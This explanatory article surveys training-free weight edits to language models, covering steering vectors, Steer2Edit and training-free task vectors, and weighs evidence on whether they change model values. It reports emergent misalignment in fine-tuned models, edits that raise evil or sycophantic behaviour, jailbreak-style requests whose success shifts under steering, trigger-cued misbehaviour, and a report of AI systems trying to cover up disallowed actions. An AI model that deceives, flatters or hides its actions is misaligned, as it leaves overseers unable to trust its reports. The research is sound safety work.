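# What training-free weight edits can and cannot reliably change about model values

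## What a training-free weight edit is and how to judge one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. A training-free weight edit changes some of those numbers by a formula, without training the edited model further. Researchers have used such edits to stop models from refusing requests, to reduce flattery and toxic language, and to change the moral judgments they give. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, describe an edit that takes seconds to compute and leaves an ordinary model file, which runs as fast as the original and needs no special software.

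Establishing what an edit has done is harder. A model that gives new answers on a test may have changed only on questions like those in the test, or in ways that nobody looked for. Most of the measurements come from open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to about 30 billion weights. Results could differ in the larger models that companies sell access to.

### Weights, activations and directions

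A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. Each layer in turn reads the residual stream, multiplies what it reads by its own matrices, and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a component called the MLP processes each token separately. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 16 attention heads in each.

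A model's activations are the numbers it computes at a layer while processing a text. They change with every token, while the weights stay fixed across texts.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. How far an activation lies along a direction can track a concept. In *From Weights to Activations*, a survey of ways to adapt models, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review evidence that models encode sentiment, truthfulness and even political ideology this way. They do not claim that every concept is encoded like this, and their argument requires only approximate structure that is stable enough for pushing an activation along a direction to have a predictable effect.

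The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means: average the activations on texts that show a behavior, average them on texts that do not, and subtract. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for harmful answers in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They took 50 prompts, each with one harmful and one acceptable answer. For each answer they averaged the activations at a given layer over all its tokens, which gives $\bar h_i^{\,m}$ for the harmful answer to prompt $i$ and $\bar h_i^{\,a}$ for the acceptable one. The direction is then

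$$v=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar h_i^{\,m}-\bar h_i^{\,a}\right),\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The second step scales the vector to length one. The resulting direction, $v$, also includes any other difference between the two sets of answers. If the harmful answers are blunter, for example, $v$ partly represents bluntness. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may carry such differences of content or style, so they tested it by adding it to the activations at layer 23 while the models wrote. Harmful answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 in a model trained on bad medical advice, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in one trained on reckless sports advice. A vector added to activations to change a model's behavior is called a steering vector.

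The method also depends on how the activations are distributed. Zhu and Khalili model the activations with and without a behavior as two Gaussian clouds. If both clouds are round and equally wide, the right direction to push along is the line between their centers. If they share a stretched shape, the best direction is at an angle to that line. If their shapes differ, no single direction is right for every activation.

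Several of the edits also depend on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight. A very common form that uses fewer computing resources leaves the model's own matrices frozen and learns a LoRA adapter, a small correction added to each of them. The correction is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, and the dimension they share sets its rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-32 correction takes 262,144 numbers and a rank-one correction takes 8,192. A rank-one correction responds to a single direction in the matrix's input and adds a single direction to its output.

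### What the name leaves out

In training, a program calculates the gradient, which is how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step, and repeats this many thousands of times. Zhu and Khalili use "training-free" for methods that change behavior without updating the model this way. The simplest case is a fixed steering vector. A layer turns its input $h$ into $Wh+b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant list of numbers called the bias. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ gives $Wh+(b+\alpha v)$. Storing $b+\alpha v$ in place of $b$ makes the steering a permanent part of the weights.

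Edits called training-free often still depend on training or optimization. Zhu and Khalili train a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a model's activations, and derive their edit from it. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from, so computing one requires an already fine-tuned model. A rank-one edit of a fact or a judgment uses a small optimization to find the output that the changed matrix should produce.

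Merging, which combines models by averaging or adding their weights, also requires the models to share a starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining networks without additional training, but they call a shared starting model the most important condition for success. Shuffling the units inside a layer, along with the weights that lead in and out, doesn't change a network's behavior, so two networks trained from scratch will put the same function in different units, and averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from one parent mostly keep the parent's arrangement.

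Somebody also has to choose the layer and strength of an edit, usually by trying several options and checking how the model behaves. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) adjusted each steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This is a small search fitted to data, so "training-free" means only that nobody trains the model that receives the edit.

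Five families of edit fit that meaning.

| Family | What it needs | What it changes | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector written into the weights | Texts that show a behavior and texts that do not | In the simplest form, the bias of one or more layers | None for a fixed vector, since no matrix changes |
| Directional ablation (removing a direction) | The same kind of contrasting texts | The matrices that write to the residual stream | One in each matrix |
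| Task vector | A model fine-tuned to show the behavior, and its starting model | Every weight that the fine-tuning changed | Up to full; with LoRA, the adapter's rank |
| Merging | Two or more models fine-tuned from the same start | Every weight in which the models differ | Up to full; with LoRA, at most the adapters' ranks added together |
| Rank-one editing | A prompt, the wanted output and a short optimization | Usually one matrix | One |

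A low-rank weight change can still have a broad effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a single rank-one adapter made a model give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects.

### Outputs, dispositions and values

Suppose a model flatters its users, for example by calling a weak poem superb. A researcher builds an edit from examples about poems and stories, tests the edited model on fifty new poems, and gets plain criticism every time. But when a user then brings a business plan with an obvious flaw, the model calls the plan brilliant.

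The edit changed the model's outputs on the test questions but not its disposition, which is a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations. To show that the disposition had changed, the researcher would also have to find less flattery on subjects such as business plans, school essays and political arguments, including subjects not used to build the edit.

Even then, a model that no longer flatters anyone it talks to might still advise a manager to praise an employee's bad work, or prefer a comforting false answer to an accurate one when grading answers written by others. An ordinary flattery test would miss these cases because nobody in the conversation is seeking a compliment. If the edit also moves such choices toward candor, it has changed a value, which here means a disposition that shows in judgments and choices on unrelated subjects. The term implies nothing about inner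 experience.

### Four questions for every edit

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for comparing ways to adapt a model, including reliability, generalization, specificity and reversibility. Some of the others, such as the compute required, matter little for deciding whether a value has changed, and four questions cover what does matter.

Efficacy is whether the target behavior changed. An edit is effective if the behavior becomes less frequent on prompts that weren't used to build the edit. To support a claim about dispositions, those prompts must also cover subjects other than the original one. The comparison should include a random edit of the same size, because any disturbance to a model can change its behavior. Haseeb and Tahir found such an effect in an experiment on activations rather than weights. In a model trained on bad medical advice, they replaced the contributions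 of five selected attention heads with those of the original model, and harmful answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered the rate to 33.5%, about a third as large a drop. In the finance model, replacing the selected heads lowered the rate from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random ones raised it slightly. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so these figures are rough.

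Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes only its target. Measuring it requires a second set of tests, run before and after the edit, on things the edit was not meant to change, such as mathematics, factual knowledge, coherence and willingness to answer. These tests also help interpret the efficacy result, because a model can stop flattering users simply because it has become incoherent or refuses every question. For this reason, Domingues and colleagues track capability, coherence and refusals alongside harmful behavior.

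Durability is how much of the edit's effect survives later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning for a new task or merging with another model. To measure it, a researcher makes an ordinary change of this kind and repeats the original test. Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility as an advantage, and it is one for a developer who wants to switch an adaptation on and off. But once the edited weights are public, easy reversal can become a weakness, because other people may undo the edit on purpose or by accident.

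The last question is whether the edit removed the behavior or only suppressed it. A suppressed behavior is easier to bring back than it would be to produce in a model that never had it, while a removed one is just as hard. The most direct check is a relearning test, which briefly retrains both the edited model and a model that never showed the behavior on a few examples of it, then compares how fast they learn. The second model is essential because almost any model will learn to flatter if trained to. A probe gives weaker evidence. It may find that the edited model's activations still separate flattery from honest praise, but a model needs that distinction just to recognize flattery in a text.

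A suppressed behavior can also return without any retraining. According to Domingues and colleagues, some remedies for harmful behavior yield models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when the prompt contains a particular cue. An edit can also last through unrelated fine-tuning without having removed the behavior. For example, an edit against flattery might survive months of fine-tuning on legal documents but fail after fine-tuning on ten flattering examples.

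Training is an imperfect baseline for judging weight edits. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's Claude models and other AI systems have shown notable unwanted behavior, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. But training can change behavior well beyond the tests it was built on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report trained fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, that carried over to a benchmark kept out of development and to long audit conversations.

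### Emergent misalignment and the models built to show it

Testing whether an edit removes a disposition is easier when researchers know where the disposition came from, as they do with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some answers it advocated eradicating humanity.

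Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and each dataset had this effect. A model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not cause broad misalignment.

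Wang and colleagues found a direction inside the model associated with toxic characters in text. Pushing the original GPT-4o along it produced misaligned answers, and pushing the misaligned models the other way suppressed them. They suspect that narrow training strengthens a representation the model already had. If so, removing what the fine-tuning added would leave the underlying representation in place. But the cause is still disputed, and Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations based on the intent implied by the training data and on the training process itself. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples reduced the measured misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to zero. This result demonstrates efficacy, but a relearning test would be needed to show whether the misalignment was gone or only dormant.

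GPT-4o's weights are not public, so edits have to be tested on smaller, open models. Turner and colleagues released a set of small open models deliberately trained to be misaligned, which researchers call model organisms. They also released the training data, which consist of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used the medical and financial versions, which are LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish the trained behavior, bad answers within the field of the training data, from the emergent behavior, bad answers to general questions. An edit can reduce one more than the other.

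These models suit the four questions because the starting model is available. It serves as the model that never had the behavior, and subtracting its weights from those of a fine-tuned model gives exactly what the fine-tuning changed. However, the fine-tuned models give misaligned answers only some of the time. Haseeb and Tahir trained their three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the same data, with between 337 and 397 update steps each, and tested them on 168 prompts outside the training fields. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the financial model 34.5%. An answer counted as misaligned only if a language model judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

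The recipe can also fail to produce a misaligned model. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of training models to explain other models' activations, fine-tuned six models on the same three kinds of bad advice, but half of each dataset was ordinary chat. Only one, a Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18%. An edit tested on one of the other five would have had almost no misalignment to remove.

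Rates like these depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, and many studies ask fewer than ten questions. Domingues and colleagues note that the judge and the cutoff scores also affect the result. They count a case as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the bad content fall outside the training field and the change is more than a loss of ability. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans, in eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed widely in which behaviors had changed. An edit that halves the overall rate could therefore leave a behavior such as deception unchanged.

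## Steering vectors written into the weights: evil, sycophancy and hallucination

A program can steer a model by replacing an activation $x$ at some layer with $x+\alpha s$ as the model runs, where $s$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The model behaves as before once the program stops, but researchers have found several ways to make the push permanent. The strength of the push depends on the input in some of these methods but not in others.

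### Building the vector

Most steering vectors are differences in means, but they are computed from different kinds of examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed a behavior and one that did not, randomly assigned to the letters A and B. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter for each answer and averaged the differences. Because the two texts differ by only that letter, few unrelated differences can affect the vector. However, the vector comes from picking a letter, which is a different task from writing a reply.

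In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) computed a trait's vector from written replies. They paired 20 questions with five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) written to elicit the trait and five written to discourage it, and sampled ten replies to each pair. They used a judge model to discard replies that were incoherent or did not match the instruction. The vector is the difference in means between the two sets of replies. The system prompt was still in the model's input when it processed each reply, so the vector may partly represent being told to behave a certain way.

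A third approach needs no example replies. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through an original model and a copy they had fine-tuned on bad data. They averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for whatever the fine-tuning changed.

### Folding the vector into a layer

A fixed steering vector can be written into the weights with the bias change described earlier. Since $Wx+b+\alpha s = Wx+(b+\alpha s)$, storing $b+\alpha s$ as the new bias has the same effect as adding $\alpha s$ every time the layer runs. If the layer has no bias, the edit has to create one with the value $\alpha s$.

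A model with a steering vector written into its weights as a bias matches a model steered at runtime only if the runtime program adds the vector at every token, because a bias acts on every token the model reads or writes. Tan and colleagues added their vector only at the last token, and Cao and colleagues added theirs while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens, so their results may not carry over to the edited model.

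Zhu and Khalili fold in a more flexible push, one that depends on the activation. Suppose the layer's output is $y=Wx+b$ and the push is $\alpha(Ay+c)$, where $A$ is a matrix and $c$ a constant vector. The steered output is $(I+\alpha A)y+\alpha c$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The new weights and bias are then

$$W'=(I+\alpha A)W,\qquad b'=(I+\alpha A)b+\alpha c.$$

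When $A$ is zero, the edit adds only a constant vector, which can be supplied by the bias of any matrix that writes to the residual stream. A nonzero $A$ is a problem when the edit targets the residual stream itself, because the stream's existing contents pass forward unchanged along a path that has no matrix to multiply by $I+\alpha A$.

Zhu and Khalili also tested whether the flexibility helps. They steered Llama-2-7B toward truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored it by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The flexible push scored 20.43%. Replacing it with its average over the training examples lowered the score to 13.47%, so their method relied largely on adapting the push to the input. However, an ordinary difference-in-means vector scored 18.82%.

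### How reliably steering works

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. Tan and colleagues tested vectors for 40 datasets, covering personality, political views, attitudes to AI risk and other subjects, on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favored the answer that showed the behavior at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line whose slope is positive if the vector works as intended. In every dataset the slope varied widely from question to question. On several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that steering toward the behavior made the model less likely to choose it.

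Some of this variation was unrelated to the behavior. On one dataset the vector worked better when the answer matching the behavior was labeled B, and on another when it was labeled A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data used to build the vectors. When they changed the system prompt or the user's message and reused the old vectors, most still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. The vectors transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for edits meant to produce behavior the model does not normally show.

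These models are old, but later work has examined why some behaviors are harder to steer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between the two answers in each pair. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If they scatter, their average may describe few of the pairs well.

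Steering was also more reliable on datasets where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun measured this separation as the gap between the two averages divided by the spread around them. Both findings fit the explanation that steering fails when a single straight direction describes the behavior poorly. Braun also built vectors for the same behavior from seven styles of prompt. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily the model's only representation of that behavior.

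In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviors and found no relation between the separation of positive and negative examples and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.045). The apparent conflict with Braun's result may come from differences in method. Bas and Novak measured separation by the raw size of the gap, while Braun divided the gap by the spread, and a large gap means little if the examples on each side are even more scattered. Braun also scored steering by comparing answer letters, while Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 grade written replies.

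Steering also made written replies worse. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the target trait first grew and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all their trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models they prompted to show the trait. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

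Steering did about as well as prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behavior such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but far worse for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen tendencies a model already has but is bad at supplying knowledge. The ranking of behaviors is less certain than these scores make it look, because personality traits peaked lower than stock characters such as pirates in their tests of different steering strengths but scored well above them in the comparison with prompting.

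### Editing single heads and neurons

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to decide which parts of the model to change. They look at each attention head and each neuron in the MLPs, and ask how far its average output points along the vector. Let $W$ be the matrix through which one of these parts writes to the residual stream, $\mu$ its average input, and $\hat s$ the steering vector scaled to length one. The score is

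$$g=\cos(\hat s,W\mu),$$

which runs from −1 (directly against the vector) to 1 (directly along it). The edit adds the rank-one matrix

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,\hat s\,\hat k^{\top},\qquad \hat k=\frac{W^{\top}\hat s}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat s\rVert},\qquad \lambda=\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho a,\,0)}{\rho(1-a)}.$$

The constants $\rho$ and $a$ control how large the edits are and how many parts are edited. With $\rho=0.5$ and $a=0.4$, for example, the cutoff $\rho a$ is 0.2. A head with a score of 0.5 gets $\lambda=1$, one with −0.3 gets about −0.33, and one with 0.1 is unchanged.

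Multiplying the edit by an input $x$ shows what it does:

$$\Delta W x=\frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat s\rVert}\,(\hat s^{\top}Wx)\,\hat s.$$

The term in brackets is what the head already writes along the steering direction for that input. A positive $\lambda$ amplifies this contribution, and a negative $\lambda$ shrinks it or, if large enough in magnitude, reverses it. Setting $\lambda=-\lVert W^{\top}\hat s\rVert$ removes the contribution entirely, which is directional ablation applied to a single head. A bias adds the same amount for every input.

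Sun and colleagues compared their edits with three kinds of temporary steering, choosing settings on separate validation questions. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on average for refusing harmful requests and by 9.8% for truthfulness. They tested refusal on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In both cases, most of the change was in a few attention heads. By contrast, edits to shorten a model's reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers.

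### Training-free task vectors

Perin and colleagues start from a steering vector too, but they build the other half of the edit from the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be split into a sum of rank-one pieces, a step called singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$, multiplies the signal by $\sigma_i$, and writes it along one output direction $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Perin and colleagues keep the $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$, choose a sign for each from the average input $\mu$, and send everything to the steering direction $\bar s$, which has length one:

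$$\Delta W=\bar s\,q^{\top},\qquad q=\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu^{\top}v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i .$$

The edited matrix is $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$. $\Delta W$ is called a training-free task vector because it is meant to serve the same purpose as an ordinary task vector, which is computed by subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, but without the fine-tuning. In practice, the edit is applied to the output matrices of the attention heads in a block of middle layers.

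One of the construction's three useful properties is that $\Delta W$ has the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) as $W$. So $\alpha$ is the relative size of the change, and the chosen values of 0.03 to 0.05 mean changes of 3% to 5%.

The steering property says that the edit pushes the average input the right way. Applied to $\mu$, it gives

$$\Delta W\mu=(q^{\top}\mu)\,\bar s=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\,|\mu^{\top}v_i|\Big)\bar s,$$

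and a sum of absolute values cannot be negative.

Because the conversion is linear, adding the edits for two vectors gives the same result as one edit built from their sum. This is exact only if both edits use the same average input, $\mu$. Perin and colleagues estimate $\mu$ separately for each trait, so it holds approximately in their experiments. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *First-Order Steering*, deriving steering vectors from the weight changes in LoRA adapters.

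A small example makes the formula concrete. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar s=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input directions of $W$ are the two axes, with $\sigma_1=3$ and $\sigma_2=1$. The average input is positive along one axis and negative along the other, so $q=(3,-1)$ and

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&-0.6\\2.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

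The squared entries of $\Delta W$ sum to 10, as do those of $W$. Multiplying the average input by $\Delta W$ gives $(3,4)$, which is five times $\bar s$. With $\alpha=0.04$, the edit moves the layer's output for that input from $(3,-2)$ to $(3.12,-1.84)$, a small step in the steering direction.

For $x=(1,3)$, however, $q^{\top}x$ is zero and the edit does nothing. For $x=(1,4)$, $q^{\top}x$ is −1 and the edit pushes the output away from the trait. The guarantee covers only the average input, so this kind of edit can still push the output the wrong way for particular inputs, much as Tan and colleagues found for ordinary steering.

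### Raising and suppressing three traits

Perin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the Persona Vectors benchmark, which covers evil (malicious replies), hallucination (made-up facts) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence.

The test of whether an edit could raise a trait used 20 questions, with no instruction to show the trait, and sampled ten replies to each. The reported result for each method came from the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept average coherence at 70 or more. The suppression test reversed the sign of the same edit and added system prompts instructing the model to show the trait.

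Two of the compared methods require fine-tuning. An ordinary task vector comes from a model fine-tuned on replies that show the trait. Contrastive weight steering uses the difference between a model fine-tuned on such replies and one fine-tuned on replies without the trait.

| Test | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
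|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise evil, Llama | 0.00 | 14.06 | 26.69 | 63.26 | 95.62 | 90.67 |
| Raise hallucination, Llama | 17.03 | 61.51 | 89.25 | 98.55 | 94.54 | 99.09 |
| Raise sycophancy, Llama | 3.60 | 63.86 | 81.44 | 94.64 | 89.55 | 87.13 |
| Raise evil, Qwen | 0.00 | 8.58 | 5.04 | 61.96 | 74.45 | 65.64 |
| Raise hallucination, Qwen | 11.46 | 88.96 | 94.23 | 99.80 | 73.98 | 99.96 |
| Raise sycophancy, Qwen | 4.35 | 90.46 | 50.39 | 89.78 | 60.13 | 91.02 |
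| Suppress evil, Llama | 95.42 | 58.67 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 8.59 | 1.64 |
| Suppress hallucination, Llama | 97.53 | 79.13 | 5.31 | 1.85 | 26.02 | 3.26 |
| Suppress sycophancy, Llama | 92.06 | 53.65 | 5.31 | 14.62 | 32.29 | 24.91 |
| Suppress evil, Qwen | 69.85 | 12.77 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 24.46 | 0.00 |
| Suppress hallucination, Qwen | 79.94 | 38.61 | 34.31 | 0.14 | 33.66 | 0.00 |
| Suppress sycophancy, Qwen | 64.72 | 10.88 | 3.69 | 3.14 | 10.48 | 5.79 |

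The new method raised traits more than the other training-free methods in five of six cases and was 0.68 points behind steering in the sixth. Evil was the hardest trait to raise. In Llama, the training-free task vector scored 63.26 for evil, compared with 95.62 for the fine-tuned one, and its average coherence was 70.55, barely above the cutoff. Perin and colleagues note that middling trait averages often combine prompts that reliably bring out the trait with others that hardly do, so a score of 63 does not mean that every reply was moderately malicious.

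Two tests measured any loss of ability from the edits: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The results below are for raising evil and suppressing sycophancy in Llama.

| Accuracy, % | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, raising evil | 68.26 | 67.29 | 63.48 | 68.27 | 65.21 |
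| GSM8K, raising evil | 77.10 | 75.82 | 74.91 | 76.42 | 59.97 |
| MMLU, suppressing sycophancy | 68.26 | 68.06 | 62.18 | 68.42 | 66.96 |
| GSM8K, suppressing sycophancy | 77.10 | 76.27 | 72.78 | 77.03 | 76.72 |

Steer2Edit suppressed sycophancy in Llama more than the training-free task vector did, but it lowered MMLU by six points, while the task vector did not lower it at all. When Steer2Edit was used to suppress hallucination in Qwen, MMLU fell to 24.11%, about chance for four options, GSM8K fell to 0.80%, and the replies scored 0.09 for coherence. The model was too damaged for that edit's score of 34.31 to be a meaningful measure of hallucination. Contrastive weight steering did similar damage in Llama, where suppressing hallucination cut GSM8K to 0.30%. The largest loss from a single training-free task vector was 5.91 points on GSM8K, from suppressing hallucination in Qwen.

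Some details of the setup affect how reliable the rankings are. Perin and colleagues tuned every method to raise traits and then flipped the sign to suppress them, so other settings might have suppressed the traits better or done less damage. They also applied steering at one layer, while their own method edited between 6 and 17 layers. To check whether this mattered, they ran both methods on Llama at layer 16 over a range of strengths, and their method still raised traits with a smaller loss of MMLU accuracy.

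They suggest that the advantage comes from placing the intervention in the weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a constant vector stored in a bias gives exactly the same outputs as steering at every token. A likelier reason is the factor $q^{\top}x$, which makes the intervention stronger for some inputs than for others. Zhu and Khalili's result on TruthfulQA also supports this explanation, but nobody has yet tried a training-free task vector with that factor held constant.

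The method also worked in other models. It raised the evil score from 0 to 84.00 in gemma-4-E2B and to 68.51 in Ministral-3-14B, and raised the sycophancy and hallucination scores above 90 in both. The choice of matrices mattered more than the choice of model. In Llama, editing the MLPs gave weaker control and less coherent replies than editing the attention heads.

### What suppression means here

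Without a prompt asking for malice, the unedited Llama scores 0.00 on evil. With such prompts, it scores 95.42 before the edit and 0.49 after. The unedited model had no malicious habit for the edit to remove, at least on these questions, so the test measures resistance to a prompt more than the loss of a standing value. That resistance could be very useful to a company that doesn't want users to be able to make the model play a malicious character.

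A model could also resist these prompts because it has stopped following system prompts in general. Perin and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing each single edit against prompts for the other two traits. The edit against evil lowered Llama's hallucination score only from 97.53 to 93.79, so the model was still following the hallucination prompts. The same edit lowered its sycophancy score more, from 92.06 to 71.32.

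The edit against hallucination was much less specific. In Llama it cut evil from 95.42 to 26.22 and sycophancy to 50.57. In Qwen it cut evil to 0.02 and sycophancy to 6.61, nearly as low as the edits made for those traits did. It may have changed something that all three traits share in Qwen, or weakened the model's response to instructions. Testing a few harmless role prompts, such as a request to talk like a pirate, would help distinguish these explanations, but Perin and colleagues report no such test.

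Other tests used standard benchmarks, which come closer to measuring a disposition because they do not instruct the model to show a trait. The sycophancy questions measured how often a model sides with a user's stated opinion. Llama did so 95.25% of the time on questions about language research, 91.16% on philosophy and 83.48% on politics. After the edit against sycophancy, these rates fell to 92.09%, 88.24% and 75.31%. These drops of about 3 to 8 points are much smaller than the 77-point drop on the prompted test. In Qwen, the score on politics didn't fall at all.

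Results for the other two traits were similar. On Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment, the edit against evil raised Llama's score from 50.06% to 55.48% and Qwen's from 48.74% to 53.29%. The edit against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.58% to 39.17% in Llama and from 47.98% to 52.75% in Qwen. The moral judgment gain is modest, but it comes closest of these results to a change in values, because the test questions don't resemble the ones used to build the vector.

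Llama's measured sycophancy before editing also varied by benchmark. It scored 3.60 out of 100 on the Persona Vectors questions and over 83% on every set of opinion questions. On the Persona Vectors questions, an edit therefore had almost no sycophancy to suppress unless the model was prompted to be sycophantic.

Adding all three edits suppressed all three traits, as we would expect if their effects were linear. Llama's prompted scores fell to 0.03 for evil, 1.54 for hallucination and 1.94 for sycophancy, with no loss on GSM8K. But the coherence of its replies to the sycophancy prompts dropped from 89.48 to 61.14, which makes the low sycophancy score harder to interpret. In Qwen, the combined edit lowered the GSM8K score by nine points.

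Perin and colleagues did not fine-tune their edited models afterwards or run a relearning test, and Sun and colleagues report no such tests of Steer2Edit. It is therefore unclear whether these edits remove a behavior or only suppress it. There is little reason to assume they remove it, since each edit changes a matrix by a few percent and anyone who has the added rank-one matrix can subtract it.

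### Side effects on safety

MMLU and GSM8K contain no harmful requests, so they can't show whether an edit has changed what a model refuses. Perin and colleagues warn that even harmless edits may weaken safety training, but they didn't test this.

Experiments with temporary steering suggest that studies of these weight edits should also measure compliance with harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights toward traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy, none chosen for a connection to refusal, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. With plain requests, the compliance rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With requests written to get around safety training, it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending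 on the trait. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models comply more, while steering toward coordination with other AIs made them comply less.

Li and colleagues traced most of this side effect to the overlap between the steering vectors and each model's refusal direction, which they computed from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed compliance under one type of attack. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relation. When they removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the side effect shrank, which is good evidence that the overlap causes it. This also suggests that checking the overlap before writing a steering vector into a model would be an easy precaution.

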